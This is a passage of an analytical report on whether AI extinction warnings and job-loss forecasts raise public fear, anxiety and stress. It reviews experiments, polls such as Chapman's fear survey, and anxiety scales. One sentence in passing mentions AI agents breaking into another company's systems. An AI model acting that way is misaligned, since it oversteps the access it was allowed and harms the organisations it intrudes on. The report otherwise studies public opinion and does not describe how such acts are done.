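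The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by 0.25 if one reader in four moved up one step, say from 3 to 4, and nobody else moved. If the ratings had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) of 1.2 points, which would be typical for such a scale, the average reader of the headlines would be at about the 58th percentile of the control group instead of the 50th. Most statisticians would call that a small effect, but it is quite a lot for five headlines, especially as the participants had already lived through a year of news about extinction.

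The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the increase was 0.31, or about 3 percent of the scale's range. The increase on the five-point scale was 6 percent of the range, so the size of the effect depends partly on how the researchers ask the question.

Hoes and Gilardi also had to account for the number of hypotheses they tested. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. But even when there is no effect, one test in twenty will fall below 0.05 by chance. The third experiment had 24 hypotheses. In 24 independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance that at least one falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 percent. Adjusted p-values correct for this by raising each p-value to reflect the number of tests. After adjustment,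 the p-value for the 0.25-point increase is 0.01, still below 0.05, but the p-value for the increase on the ten-point scale rises from 0.04 to 0.25.

The capability question also mixed two judgments by asking how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A person can think AI is capable of destroying humanity, as nuclear weapons are, without expecting it to happen. To separate these, the researchers added questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. Participants rated present harms as clearly more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

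None of these questions measured fear. In its press statement about the experiments, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich nevertheless wrote that the headlines amplified "fears". The second experiment included a question about feelings toward AI, which would have been a better test of the critics' charge, but the article's results section covers only capability, likelihood and impact. Even a clear change in those feelings could have meant dislike of the technology rather than dread.

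### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test a different complaint, made by Lennard and Nature's editors, that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI already does. If they are right, people who read the extinction headlines should have become less concerned about present harms.

In the first experiment, people who read extinction warnings rated AI's capability to cause present harms slightly higher, by 0.18 points on the five-point scale. The increase in the third experiment was 0.12, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The best evidence that the warnings distract people from present harms came from the second experiment, where the headlines lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points out of 10. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. But the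 third experiment repeated the question with more people and found a change of 0.11 in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. Extinction warnings therefore do not seem to reduce other worries about AI, at least in the minutes after people read them, and may add to them.

A survey is a lenient test, however, because respondents can rate every danger as serious, while a legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose. Many of the critics are thinking of legislators, regulators and funders, whom these experiments did not study.

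In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out this wider version as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies frame the discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms.

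The philosophers find the causal claims poorly supported. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success explains both the money and the warnings more simply. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Executives did sign the 2023 extinction statement, but so did many academics and others with no shares to protect. One of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he is hardly neutral. Still, the critics made the causal claim, and they have offered little evidence for it. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of extinction warnings, dealt at length with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs.

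### Longer warnings

Five headlines give people much less exposure to warnings than a book or a long article. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, an early study described in *Paper Summary*, found that mass media items could raise awareness of the extinction argument in both countries.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used more demanding material. Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans packets of articles to read and asked for their views on AI before and after. They mainly wanted to find out whether describing AI in human terms, such as "thinking", changes what readers believe about it. They added a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks to check that a single session could change anybody's views.

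The 97 people who read the Doomsday packet changed their views substantially on a set of questions that included whether humans might lose control of AI and whether its overall effect on society is good. They also began to describe chatbots in more human terms. Humanlike wording made little or no difference among the 718 people who read neutral articles. An article's claims seem to matter much more than its wording, although critics often blame careless language for the public's exaggerated ideas about AI.

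The Doomsday readers were paid and had to answer comprehension questions, so they probably read more carefully than people scrolling through X. They answered the second survey almost immediately and were not asked about their mood.

### An evening at Harvard

Hearing a warning in person exposes people to it even more strongly. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing out his argument and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

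*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median probability | 40–60% | 60–80% |
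| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |
| Mean confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 2.72 | 3.02 |

The median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only stay the same or jump to another range. It jumped by about 20 points, and the mean rose by 6. Most of the audience (54 people) did not change their answer, while 29 people raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

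Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who said they had previously heard only a little about the argument, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This fits the suggestion that early warnings have more effect than later ones. But the groups are tiny, and people described their earlier knowledge only after the talk, which may have changed how much they thought they had known.

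This audience was also very different from the public. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was around 50 percent, while the median among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 was 5 percent. In a national poll that year, 70 percent of voters agreed with the statement about global priorities, compared with 93 percent of this audience. People who spend an evening on a book with that title are presumably interested in its argument and able to cope with it.

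There was no control group, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. The event probably did cause the increase, since not much else can have happened to the audience in an hour, but it is unclear how. Some people may have found the arguments convincing, while others may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people answered only the first survey, so the matched answers are skewed if people who were unconvinced or upset were more likely to leave early.

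The survey had no questions about how people felt. Many in the audience left believing that humanity would more likely than not be destroyed or permanently disempowered if AI companies were left alone. Some may have slept badly, and some may have felt relieved that others took the problem seriously.

### Persuasive messages and frightening ones

Warnings that change people's beliefs may not make them act. In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

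They used a method called best-and-worst scaling. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so each person saw each message about three times. In the simplest way of scoring, a message gains a point whenever somebody picks it as best and loses one whenever somebody picks it as worst. A jobs message picked as best 40 times and as worst 15 times would score plus 25. The method forces people to choose, which is useful because in ordinary surveys many respondents call everything important.

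The jobs theme scored highest, followed by children. Extinction came last overall but fourth among 18-to-24-year-olds. Each theme had only three messages, so a single low-scoring one can pull down the average. The mental-health theme would have scored neutral without its message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

These scores measure how persuasive people found the messages, so they don't rank people's fears. Each set produces one best and one worst message, so the scores must balance out at zero, and some theme has to come last even if all six terrify people. Respondents could pick an extinction message as least compelling because it scared them too much to want to see it again, or because it made them laugh. The test also had no control group that saw no messages, so it can't show whether any of them changed how worried people were.

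Trippenbach and colleagues favour the first kind of explanation. They draw on terror management theory from psychology, which holds that reminders of death cause deep anxiety and that people protect themselves by avoiding, minimising or rejecting those reminders. On this account, a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" attracts attention but then triggers defences that stop people from engaging with it.

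The researchers' own results don't fit this explanation well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also evoke mass death, yet they did better than messages about extinction. In the researchers' focus groups on AI and children, participants repeatedly mentioned two teenagers who had killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots. Those deaths are painful reminders of death in general, but the children theme still came second. In the study by Hou and colleagues, 97 percent of the Doomsday readers passed the comprehension test, compared with 90 percent of those who read the neutral articles. The two groups answered different questions and were paid, but they clearly took in what they had read.

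Trippenbach and colleagues offer two other explanations that don't require a special aversion to death. People underestimate how fast a process can speed up, and they pay more attention to things they can connect with their own lives. A parent can picture a lonely teenager talking to a chatbot all night, but hardly anyone can picture a superintelligence taking over. Along with disbelief, this seems a more likely reason for extinction's low score than an aversion to death. It also suggests that many people who hear an extinction warning feel little terror, rather than feeling it and hiding from it.

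### A threat without a remedy

Research on public-health campaigns offers another reason why people might turn away. A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by frightening people, like the photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the Extended Parallel Process Model, which describes how people respond in two steps. They first judge whether the threat is serious and likely to affect them, and ignore the message if they think it isn't. If they think it is, they become afraid and consider whether the proposed remedy works and whether they could carry it out.

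People who think a threat is serious and believe they can do something about it try to control the danger, for example by giving up smoking. People who think it is serious but see no workable remedy try to control their fear instead, by changing the subject, doubting the evidence or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them. Campaigners who use this model therefore pair each threat with recommendations that people believe they can follow, which *Climate Catastrophe*, a study of fear appeals about the climate, calls "efficacy" messaging.

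Extinction warnings do poorly by this standard because ordinary readers can't align a superintelligence, whereas a smoker can respond to a health warning by quitting. Coxon's posts described a severe threat but gave readers nothing to do about it, as Forlini complained. Shumer's essay on jobs follows the model much more closely because it includes advice about savings and daily practice, although the surveys show little sign that people took that advice.

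Avoidance would affect both sides of this dispute, because it protects people from lasting distress but also makes the warning useless. People would be worst off if they could neither act on the threat nor stop thinking about it. LeCun describes something close to this, and the model is less informative about such people.

For her master's dissertation at Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version covered only the dangers, one stressed promising work on reducing them, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control. Unusually, Roniger also asked people which emotions they had felt while reading.

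The frightening article raised the perceived risk of extinction the most. Among those who read it, 9 percent rated that risk "extremely high", the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. People who felt more fear also saw more risk, though seeing more risk may have caused the fear. Readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, and this somewhat reduced its effect.

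All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful one, apparently because it persuaded people that regulation could work, as the two-step model would predict. But the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most, and feeling hopeful reduced that support.

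Readers of the frightening article, which offered no remedy, were more likely than the control group to say that they would look for more information and talk to others about AI risk in the next six months. The model would instead predict that they would want to avoid the subject. The effect was small, and people often don't do what they say they will in surveys. Roniger also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Still, her results count against the idea that one frightening article leaves most readers paralysed.

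### Telling workers that a machine could do their job

Experiments on job loss can make the threat personal, which extinction headlines can't. For *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (2023), Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner surveyed 3,012 German workers in May and June 2022. Each worker picked an occupation from a list of more than 4,000 and guessed what share of its core tasks a machine could already do. A random group then learned the official figure, based on expert assessments for Germany's employment agency.

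Two thirds of the workers had guessed too low. In the more automatable occupations, the median guess was 30 percent and the median true figure was 75 percent. The information made workers more concerned about their professional future, but only by 9.7 percent of a standard deviation, enough to move the average worker from the 50th percentile of concern to the 54th. The measure of concern covers expectations as well as worry, since it includes questions such as whether the job will still exist in a few years.

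Workers in highly automatable occupations also became more willing to prepare. Their stated chance of taking a substantial training course within two years rose by 4.6 percentage points, from 37.6 percent, and their stated chance of retraining for a new occupation rose by 5.2 points. Workers in safer occupations hardly changed their plans. Amodei and Shumer hoped for this sort of response, in which the people who need to prepare worry and prepare a little more. But when the researchers offered more information about courses and ways to pay for them, informed workers requested it no more often than the control group did.

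In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2022) told a representative sample of American workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation. Golin and Rauh report that this changed how much taxation and government support the workers wanted. Here too, the effect came mostly from people who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought.

Both experiments took place before most people had used a chatbot. The warnings would probably surprise people less now, because many office workers already think AI could replace them. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of British and American workers, finds that 40 percent of white-collar workers think it at least somewhat likely that AI or automation will replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers.

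In the experiment closest to the executives' forecasts, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Each of three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses, by a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group read no forecast. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the forecasts, taken together, increased concern about technological unemployment, but that earlier dates generally caused no more concern than later ones. None of the forecasts changed support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

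UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that people found the distant date more credible. That may be true, but the result doesn't show that the 2060 forecast worried people more than the 2026 one. If one forecast raised worry by 12 points with a p-value of 0.04 and another by 10 points with a p-value of 0.07, only the first would count as significant, though the effects are nearly the same. The safer conclusion is that bringing the deadline closer did not make the forecast noticeably more frightening. Judging by this year's employment figures, people who doubted the 2026 forecast were right. A forecast for 2030 might worry them more now that AI agents can do a day's programming without help.

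In this experiment, a deadline 36 years away worried people at least as much as a nearer one. This weakens the criticism of Amodei's "one to five years" and Suleyman's eighteen months for being so soon.

### Nobody has measured distress over time

*Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception* reports a recent experiment that did measure anxiety about AI. In it, 170 Americans read a short article about either social networks where AI agents talk only to one another or ordinary uses of AI that focus on people. The study took place soon after the launch of Moltbook, the first well-known AI-only network. Those who read about the AI-only networks saw AI as more of an existential threat, especially if they used AI a lot, and their general anxiety about AI showed a similar pattern.

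The article described a new product and was not an expert's warning, so the result is only indirectly relevant. It shows that reading about AI can raise AI anxiety for at least a few minutes, but the size of the effect is uncertain. An experiment with about 85 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, roughly twice what the extinction headlines produced, and studies this small tend to overestimate the effects they find.

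Like national polls, experiments can miss reactions that are rare but severe. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), an analysis of posts by chatbot users, describes one person who was "genuinely terrified" after taking in experts' views on AI risk and felt panic about dying young. Suppose one reader in 100 reacted like this, going from 1 to 5 on a five-point scale of fear, while the other 99 did not change. The average would rise by 0.04 points, and a typical experiment would report no effect.

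No known experiment has measured people's sleep after an AI warning or followed them for weeks to see whether their distress lasted. Researchers could test for lasting distress by sending one randomly chosen group a weekly selection of AI warnings for two months, sending another group other news, and giving both groups the GAD-7 at intervals. If scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, about 1,000 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of half a point. That study would be smaller than Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment.

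Rare but serious harm would be much harder to find. The researchers would need nearly 15,000 people in each group to detect a rise from 10 to 11 percent in the share of people who score above the GAD-7's usual cut-off. They would also need an ethics committee's permission to frighten people for two months, and to do so with high school students, the group LeCun is worried about. The experiments so far have relied on adults.

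## AI beside other sources of stress in American surveys

The experiments on AI warnings mostly measured people's reactions to a single message. Annual surveys of anxiety, fear and stress cover AI alongside matters such as rent, illness and war, so they can help show whether AI is one of Americans' main worries or one of dozens of lesser ones.

### Anxiety about "emerging technologies"

The American Psychiatric Association's *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events, Personal Finances* (2026) reports a survey of 2,201 adults by the polling company Morning Consult from 13 to 15 April 2026. Fifty-three percent were somewhat or very anxious about the impact of emerging technologies, including AI, up from 44 percent in 2025. More people were anxious about current events and paying their bills (62 percent each). When the pollsters asked about specific current events,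 71 percent were anxious about the economy.

If the 2025 sample was about as large, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a change of more than 3 points, so the nine-point rise is probably real. But in the same poll, the share of adults who felt lonely at least once a week also rose by nine points, from 33 to 42 percent, and the share who said they were more anxious than a year earlier rose from 43 to 48 percent. Part of the rise in anxiety about technology may therefore reflect a darker general mood or a difference between the two samples.

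The question also covers emerging technologies in general, so someone worried about facial recognition or self-driving cars could truthfully report anxiety. AI is the only example in the wording, so most respondents probably had it in mind, but nobody can calculate how many. The association describes the same 53 percent as both "concerned" and "anxious" in one sentence, which blurs the difference between a judgement and a feeling. Neither word means they have an anxiety disorder.

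Matt Shumer's viral essay on jobs appeared in February 2026, so the job forecasts could have contributed to the rise by April. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the extinction warnings came in September, too late to have contributed.

In the same poll, 17 percent of Americans said they had discussed their mental health with a chatbot, and 35 percent said they would be willing to talk to one instead of a professional if they were struggling. There may be no overlap between these people and those who were anxious about technology.

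### Chapman University's list of fears

Since 2014, Chapman University in California has asked Americans what they fear. For each item on a long list, respondents choose "very afraid", "afraid", "slightly afraid" or "not afraid", and Chapman ranks the items by the share who choose either of the first two. For the 2025 survey, the research company SSRS surveyed 1,015 adults from a randomly recruited panel in March and April, with a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points (Rapoport, Kline and Enterline, 2025, *Survey of American Fears Methods Report*).

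Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024) had one item on AI, which was about AI replacing people in the workforce. It ranked 24th, with 46.8 percent of adults afraid of this. It was again the only AI item in *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025), where it ranked 17th, with 49.2 percent afraid.

The climb of seven places reflects a rise of only 2.4 points in the share. The 2024 survey had 1,008 respondents, according to Popular Science's *Corrupt government officials, illness among the biggest fears of 2024* (2024), and with samples of this size a difference of less than about 5 points could easily be due to chance. Ranks exaggerate small changes because many fears are about equally common; in 2025, eight of them fell between 47 and 50 percent.

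In October 2026 Chapman announced that AI had entered Americans' top ten fears for the first time. カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), a Japanese article on the results, gives the percentages for the 1,221 adults surveyed online in April. The 2025 figures are from Chapman's earlier list.

| Fear | 2025 (%) | 2026 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupt government officials | 69.1 | 61.1 |
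| US involvement in another world war | 55.3 | 58.0 |
| AI harming the political process | not asked | 51.9 |
| A loved one becoming seriously ill | 58.9 | 51.8 |
| A loved one dying | 55.3 | 50.6 |
| Economic or financial collapse | 58.2 | 50.6 |
| AI hurting the economy | not asked | 49.7 |
| Government tracking of personal data | 52.7 | 48.9 |
| Biological warfare | 52.3 | 48.2 |
| A terrorist attack | 49.9 | 47.3 |

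Both AI items were new, so they can't show that fear of AI rose. People may have been just as afraid in 2025 that AI would harm politics, but Chapman hadn't asked them. The 2025 questionnaire, which Rapoport and colleagues reproduce, has neither item, and Chapman said in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service that its researchers had asked several questions about AI for the first time.

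The two AI fears ranked high partly because older fears declined. Seven of the eight older fears were less common than in 2025, and only fear of a world war had grown, which Christopher Bader, the sociologist who founded the survey, links to the conflict with Iran. In the 2025 ranking, the AI fears' shares of 51.9 and 49.7 percent would have placed them 13th and 17th. Biological warfare and terrorist attacks also entered the top ten in 2026, although fewer people feared them than the year before. Fears as different as corruption and a relative's illness both fell by 7 or 8 points, which is odd, and a change in the panel or question order may be partly responsible.

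### Did fear for jobs rise?

Chapman's question about jobs shows the trend better. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that fear of AI replacing people at work was among the top 25 fears in 2026. It was not in the top ten, so at most 47.3 percent of respondents were afraid of it, compared with 49.2 percent in 2025. The one AI fear that Chapman measured in all three years therefore shows no sign of growth, despite a year of prominent job forecasts.

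Over almost the same twelve months, Quinnipiac's polls found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent. The two results suggest that many more people came to believe that AI would eliminate jobs without becoming afraid of it. However, chance could hide a real rise of 2 or 3 points in fear, and so could a change in the survey that lowered everybody's answers. Even so, fear for jobs did not rise relative to the fears closest to it. In 2025 it ranked ahead of climate change and Iran using nuclear weapons, but Marketplace now places it just behind both.

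Chapman's lists also show a rise in fear of unemployment that could easily mislead someone looking for the effects of job forecasts. Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025) reports that this fear rose from 30.1 to 44.6 percent in a year. Fear of not being able to pay off college debt rose from 22.2 to 43.1 percent, and fear of not being able to pay the rent or mortgage rose by 7 points. In the 2025 questionnaire, people could answer "Doesn't apply to me" to these three items. They didn't have that option for two other items in the same block, on medical bills and money for the future, and both of those fears fell slightly.

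The pattern suggests that in 2025 Chapman calculated the three percentages only among people to whom the item applied. If 30 of 100 people fear unemployment and another 33 are retired or otherwise outside the labour market, the share who are afraid is 30 percent when everyone is counted and 45 percent when those 33 are left out. If Chapman changed its method in this way, most of the apparent surge in fear of unemployment comes from that change rather than from AI or the economy.

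### "More scared of AI than a loved one getting cancer"

Futurism, a technology news site, ran Chapman's 2026 results under the headline "Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer". Tangermann (2026) writes in the article that the fear of AI "has reached a fever pitch" and cites Politico's September poll on extinction as a similar finding. But people had answered Chapman's questions in April, five months before the extinction warnings, and the five AI fears that Marketplace mentions concern politics, the economy, the environment, jobs and personal relationships, not extinction.

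The comparison with a sick relative rests on a difference of 0.1 points, or about one person in a sample of 1,221. AI's effect on the economy ranked below both the illness and the death of a loved one. More importantly, Chapman ranks fears by how many people have them, regardless of how afraid those people are. A man who is "afraid" that AI will spoil elections and "very afraid" that his wife will fall ill adds one person to each total. Tangermann does quote a caution from Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, that "the top 10 doesn't tell the full story".

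The new questions also pair AI with things Americans already worry about. About half of respondents feared an economic collapse, whatever its cause, and 61 percent feared corrupt officials. Someone afraid for the economy may say they fear anything described as hurting it. Chapman could measure how much AI itself adds to that fear by asking a random half of the sample about AI hurting the economy and the other half about a different threat to it, such as tariffs or foreign debt.

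In Chapman University's *What Americans Fear Most in 2025* (2025), Bader says that rare events receive such vivid and frequent coverage that they "can feel like daily threats". His colleagues point out that fear of crime has increased while crime rates have fallen over the long term, and they recommend limiting exposure to alarming media. Frequent warnings about AI could increase fear in the same way. But researchers can compare fear of crime with a long record of actual crime, while the worst predictions about AI concern things that have never happened, so it is harder to say how much fear of AI would be too much.

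People who use AI regularly seem to fear it less. Among those who used it at least once a week, 46 percent were afraid that it would harm politics, compared with 55 percent of those who never used it. Seth Benzell, who studies the economics of AI at Chapman, therefore thinks fear may decline as more people use AI. The researchers can't tell whether using AI calms people or calmer people choose to use it. Adults under 30 use chatbots the most but have become more concerned in Pew's surveys, which is a reason to doubt Benzell's prediction.

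### Stress about the cost of living and about AI

The American Psychological Association runs a separate annual survey of stress. The latest, *Stress in America™ 2026: The stress of uncertainty* (2026), suggests that many adults are growing used to being stressed. The survey sampled 3,132 adults (Keating, 2026, *APA survey finds U.S. adults report stress, social withdrawal and AI*).

The cost of rent, groceries, child care and other everyday needs was a significant source of stress for 77 percent of U.S. adults, according to *Cost of living is a major stressor for 77% of U.S. adults* (2026). Seventy-two percent agreed that stress is something they simply have to live with. Thompson (2026), in *More Americans Accepting Stress As An Unavoidable Part Of Daily Life*, names uncertainty about the country as the other major cause of stress. Keating mentions that people turned to AI for support.

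The rise of AI stressed 57 percent of adults in the association's 2025 survey, a larger share than in 2024, according to Particle.news' *APA Survey Finds Division and Loneliness Driving Americans' Stress in 2025*. Misleading information stressed 69 percent, and some of that stress may also involve AI, since people increasingly see AI-generated fake pictures and videos.

In the psychiatrists' poll the same year, 44 percent said that emerging technologies including AI made them anxious. If the two surveys had measured the same thing, this figure should have been at least as high as the other, because emerging technologies include AI. It was 13 points lower, probably because one survey asked about "stress" and the other about being "anxious", and because the answers on offer and the samples differed. People readily admit to stress, while "anxious" may sound more like a symptom.

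### What happens when people have to choose

People rate AI as much less important when they must compare it with other problems. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which later tested campaign messages about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked AI below problems including unemployment, war, mental health and climate change, even though most people voice concern about AI when a pollster raises it.

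For decades Gallup has asked Americans to name, without a list to choose from, the most important problem facing the country. Through 2025 the leading answers were usually government, immigration and the economy, while advances in computers and technology typically drew 1 percent or less. Because the question doesn't mention AI, it would be a good place to look for lasting effects of the September 2026 warnings.

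When a survey gives people a long list of fears, they can say they are afraid of every item. The percentages in Chapman's 2025 list add up to show that the average respondent was afraid or very afraid of about 26 of its 67 items. For AI to be named as that person's biggest problem, it would have to outrank about 25 other fears. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, everyone rates their worry about AI at 6 out of 10 and rates one other problem, such as debt or a sick parent, at 8. All 100 would count as worried about AI in a poll that counts every score above 5, but none would name AI if asked for their biggest problem.

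Chapman's list also suggests that people can be afraid of something they rarely think about. In 2025, 35.2 percent were afraid of sharks, more than the 28.6 percent who were afraid of dying. Presumably few of them were thinking about sharks before they reached that question. A prompted answer like this can be sincere, but the fear may fade as soon as the person reaches the next question.

The wording of a question affects how many people report fear, even when the danger is the same. Nearly 50 percent feared "a terrorist attack", but in another part of the same survey 42 percent feared being a victim of terrorism. While 48.8 percent feared climate change in general, 41.5 percent feared its effects where they lived. People are more afraid for the country than for themselves, as they are with AI and jobs. Questions about AI's effects on politics or the economy will therefore probably produce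 higher figures than questions about its effects on the respondent.

Rankings, by contrast, can understate how much AI worries people. A translator who is losing work to AI might tell Gallup that the biggest problem is jobs or the economy, and Gallup would not count her fear of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues think most people see AI as one of several social and economic changes that are making life more pressured and less stable, and in their surveys women and people on lower incomes worried more about its negative effects. On this view, some of the stress that Americans attribute to bills or the state of the country is partly about AI, though nobody has measured how much.

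A worry can also do harm without ranking high in surveys. A father whose main problem is rent may still lie awake over what AI will do to his children's prospects, which adds to his stress. The rankings suggest that AI doesn't dominate Americans' worries, but they are weaker evidence that it makes none of them ill.

### One poll, five headlines

Even when pollsters ask directly about anxiety, the result depends on which answers they count. The research company Verasight asked 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026 whether they agreed with the statement "I feel anxious about the rise of AI". *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) reports that 21.2 percent strongly agreed, 39.4 percent somewhat agreed, 25.6 percent somewhat disagreed and 13.8 percent strongly disagreed.

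Verasight's own headline figure combines the first two groups. An editor could choose other combinations and write any of these headlines without changing a single answer:

| Answers counted | Percent | Possible headline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly agree | 21 | One in five Americans feels strongly anxious about AI |
| Strongly or somewhat agree | 61 | Most Americans are anxious about AI |
| Everything except strongly disagree | 86 | Only one in seven Americans firmly denies being anxious about AI |
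| Strongly or somewhat disagree | 39 | Four in ten Americans are not anxious about AI |
| Somewhat agree or somewhat disagree | 65 | Two thirds of Americans have no strong feelings about AI |

The last headline exaggerates the answers the most, since a person can somewhat agree with a statement about a strong feeling. Only about a third of the 61 percent agreed strongly. The other headlines are all fair descriptions, but they would give readers very different impressions of how Americans feel.

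The answer options also affect the results. Verasight offered no neutral option, so people with no particular feeling had to pick a side, and many may have chosen one of the two "somewhat" answers. When Pew offered a middle answer that same month, 37 percent chose it. People also tend to agree with statements in polls, whatever the statements say. In Verasight's survey, 48 percent agreed that they were excited about the possibilities AI brings to their lives, so at least 8 percent agreed that they were both anxious and excited.

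Chapman sets a stricter threshold, because it leaves out people who are "slightly afraid". Many of the respondents who somewhat agreed with Verasight's statement might have chosen that answer on Chapman's scale and not been counted. A similar difference in thresholds may also explain why the therapy company Thriveworks reported in September that only one in four Americans felt anxious about AI. Anxiety is unlikely to have fallen by more than half over a summer in which AI agents broke into another company's systems. Thriveworks' figure is close to the share who strongly agreed with Verasight's statement, although the two companies may have sampled different kinds of people.

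Many Americans feel sure that AI will do harm but report little or no anxiety about it. In Verasight's survey, 72 percent of adults agreed that AI would lead to fewer job opportunities, and the same share agreed that it threatens human connection. Those who strongly agreed made up 31 percent and 34 percent of all adults, respectively, compared with 21 percent who strongly agreed that AI made them anxious.

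It would be sensible to start with the 21 percent who strongly agreed when looking for people whose health has suffered. But they represent about 56 million adults, far too many for all of them to be ill because of AI, and some probably chose that answer to express disapproval of the technology.

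## Studies of AI worry and mental health

Polls show how many Americans strongly agree that AI makes them anxious, but not how many of those people are unwell. To find that out, researchers have to measure worry about AI and symptoms of illness in the same people, and they have published a good number of such studies since the start of 2025. Most of these studies questioned people only once, so they can't show whether the worry or the illness came first. Research on job insecurity is older and much stronger, and critics of the job forecasts can find better evidence there than in anything yet published on AI anxiety.

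### What the AI Anxiety Scale measures

The usual measure of AI anxiety is the AI Anxiety Scale, which the researchers Wang and Wang published in 2019 after testing it in Taiwan. Respondents rate their agreement with 21 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals run from 21 to 147. Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025), in *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, print the full German version. These examples are translations from it:

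| Part of the scale | Statements | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning | 8 | I am afraid of learning how to use AI products |
| Job replacement | 6 | I am afraid that AI could replace jobs |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | I am afraid that AI could get out of control and malfunction |
| AI configuration | 3 | I find humanlike AI, such as humanlike robots, intimidating |

"Sociotechnical blindness" means overlooking how much AI depends on the people who build and run it. The name implies that people who fear losing control of AI misunderstand it. Geoffrey Hinton would presumably score high on this part of the scale, though few people would doubt that he understands how AI works.

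Hajek and colleagues point out that the scale has no clinical cut-off, a score at which AI anxiety would count as a disorder. Someone who gave the neutral answer to every statement would score 84. The average among 3,270 German adults in January 2025 was 69.6, or about 3.3 per statement, which is on the disagreeing side of neutral. One in ten scored 22 or less, which means they strongly disagreed with nearly every statement. In Wang and Wang's original sample, mostly people under 40, the average was 91.4.

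None of the scale's statements is about lost sleep, trouble concentrating or missed work, so the scale can't distinguish people who think about AI every night from people who think about it only when a researcher asks.

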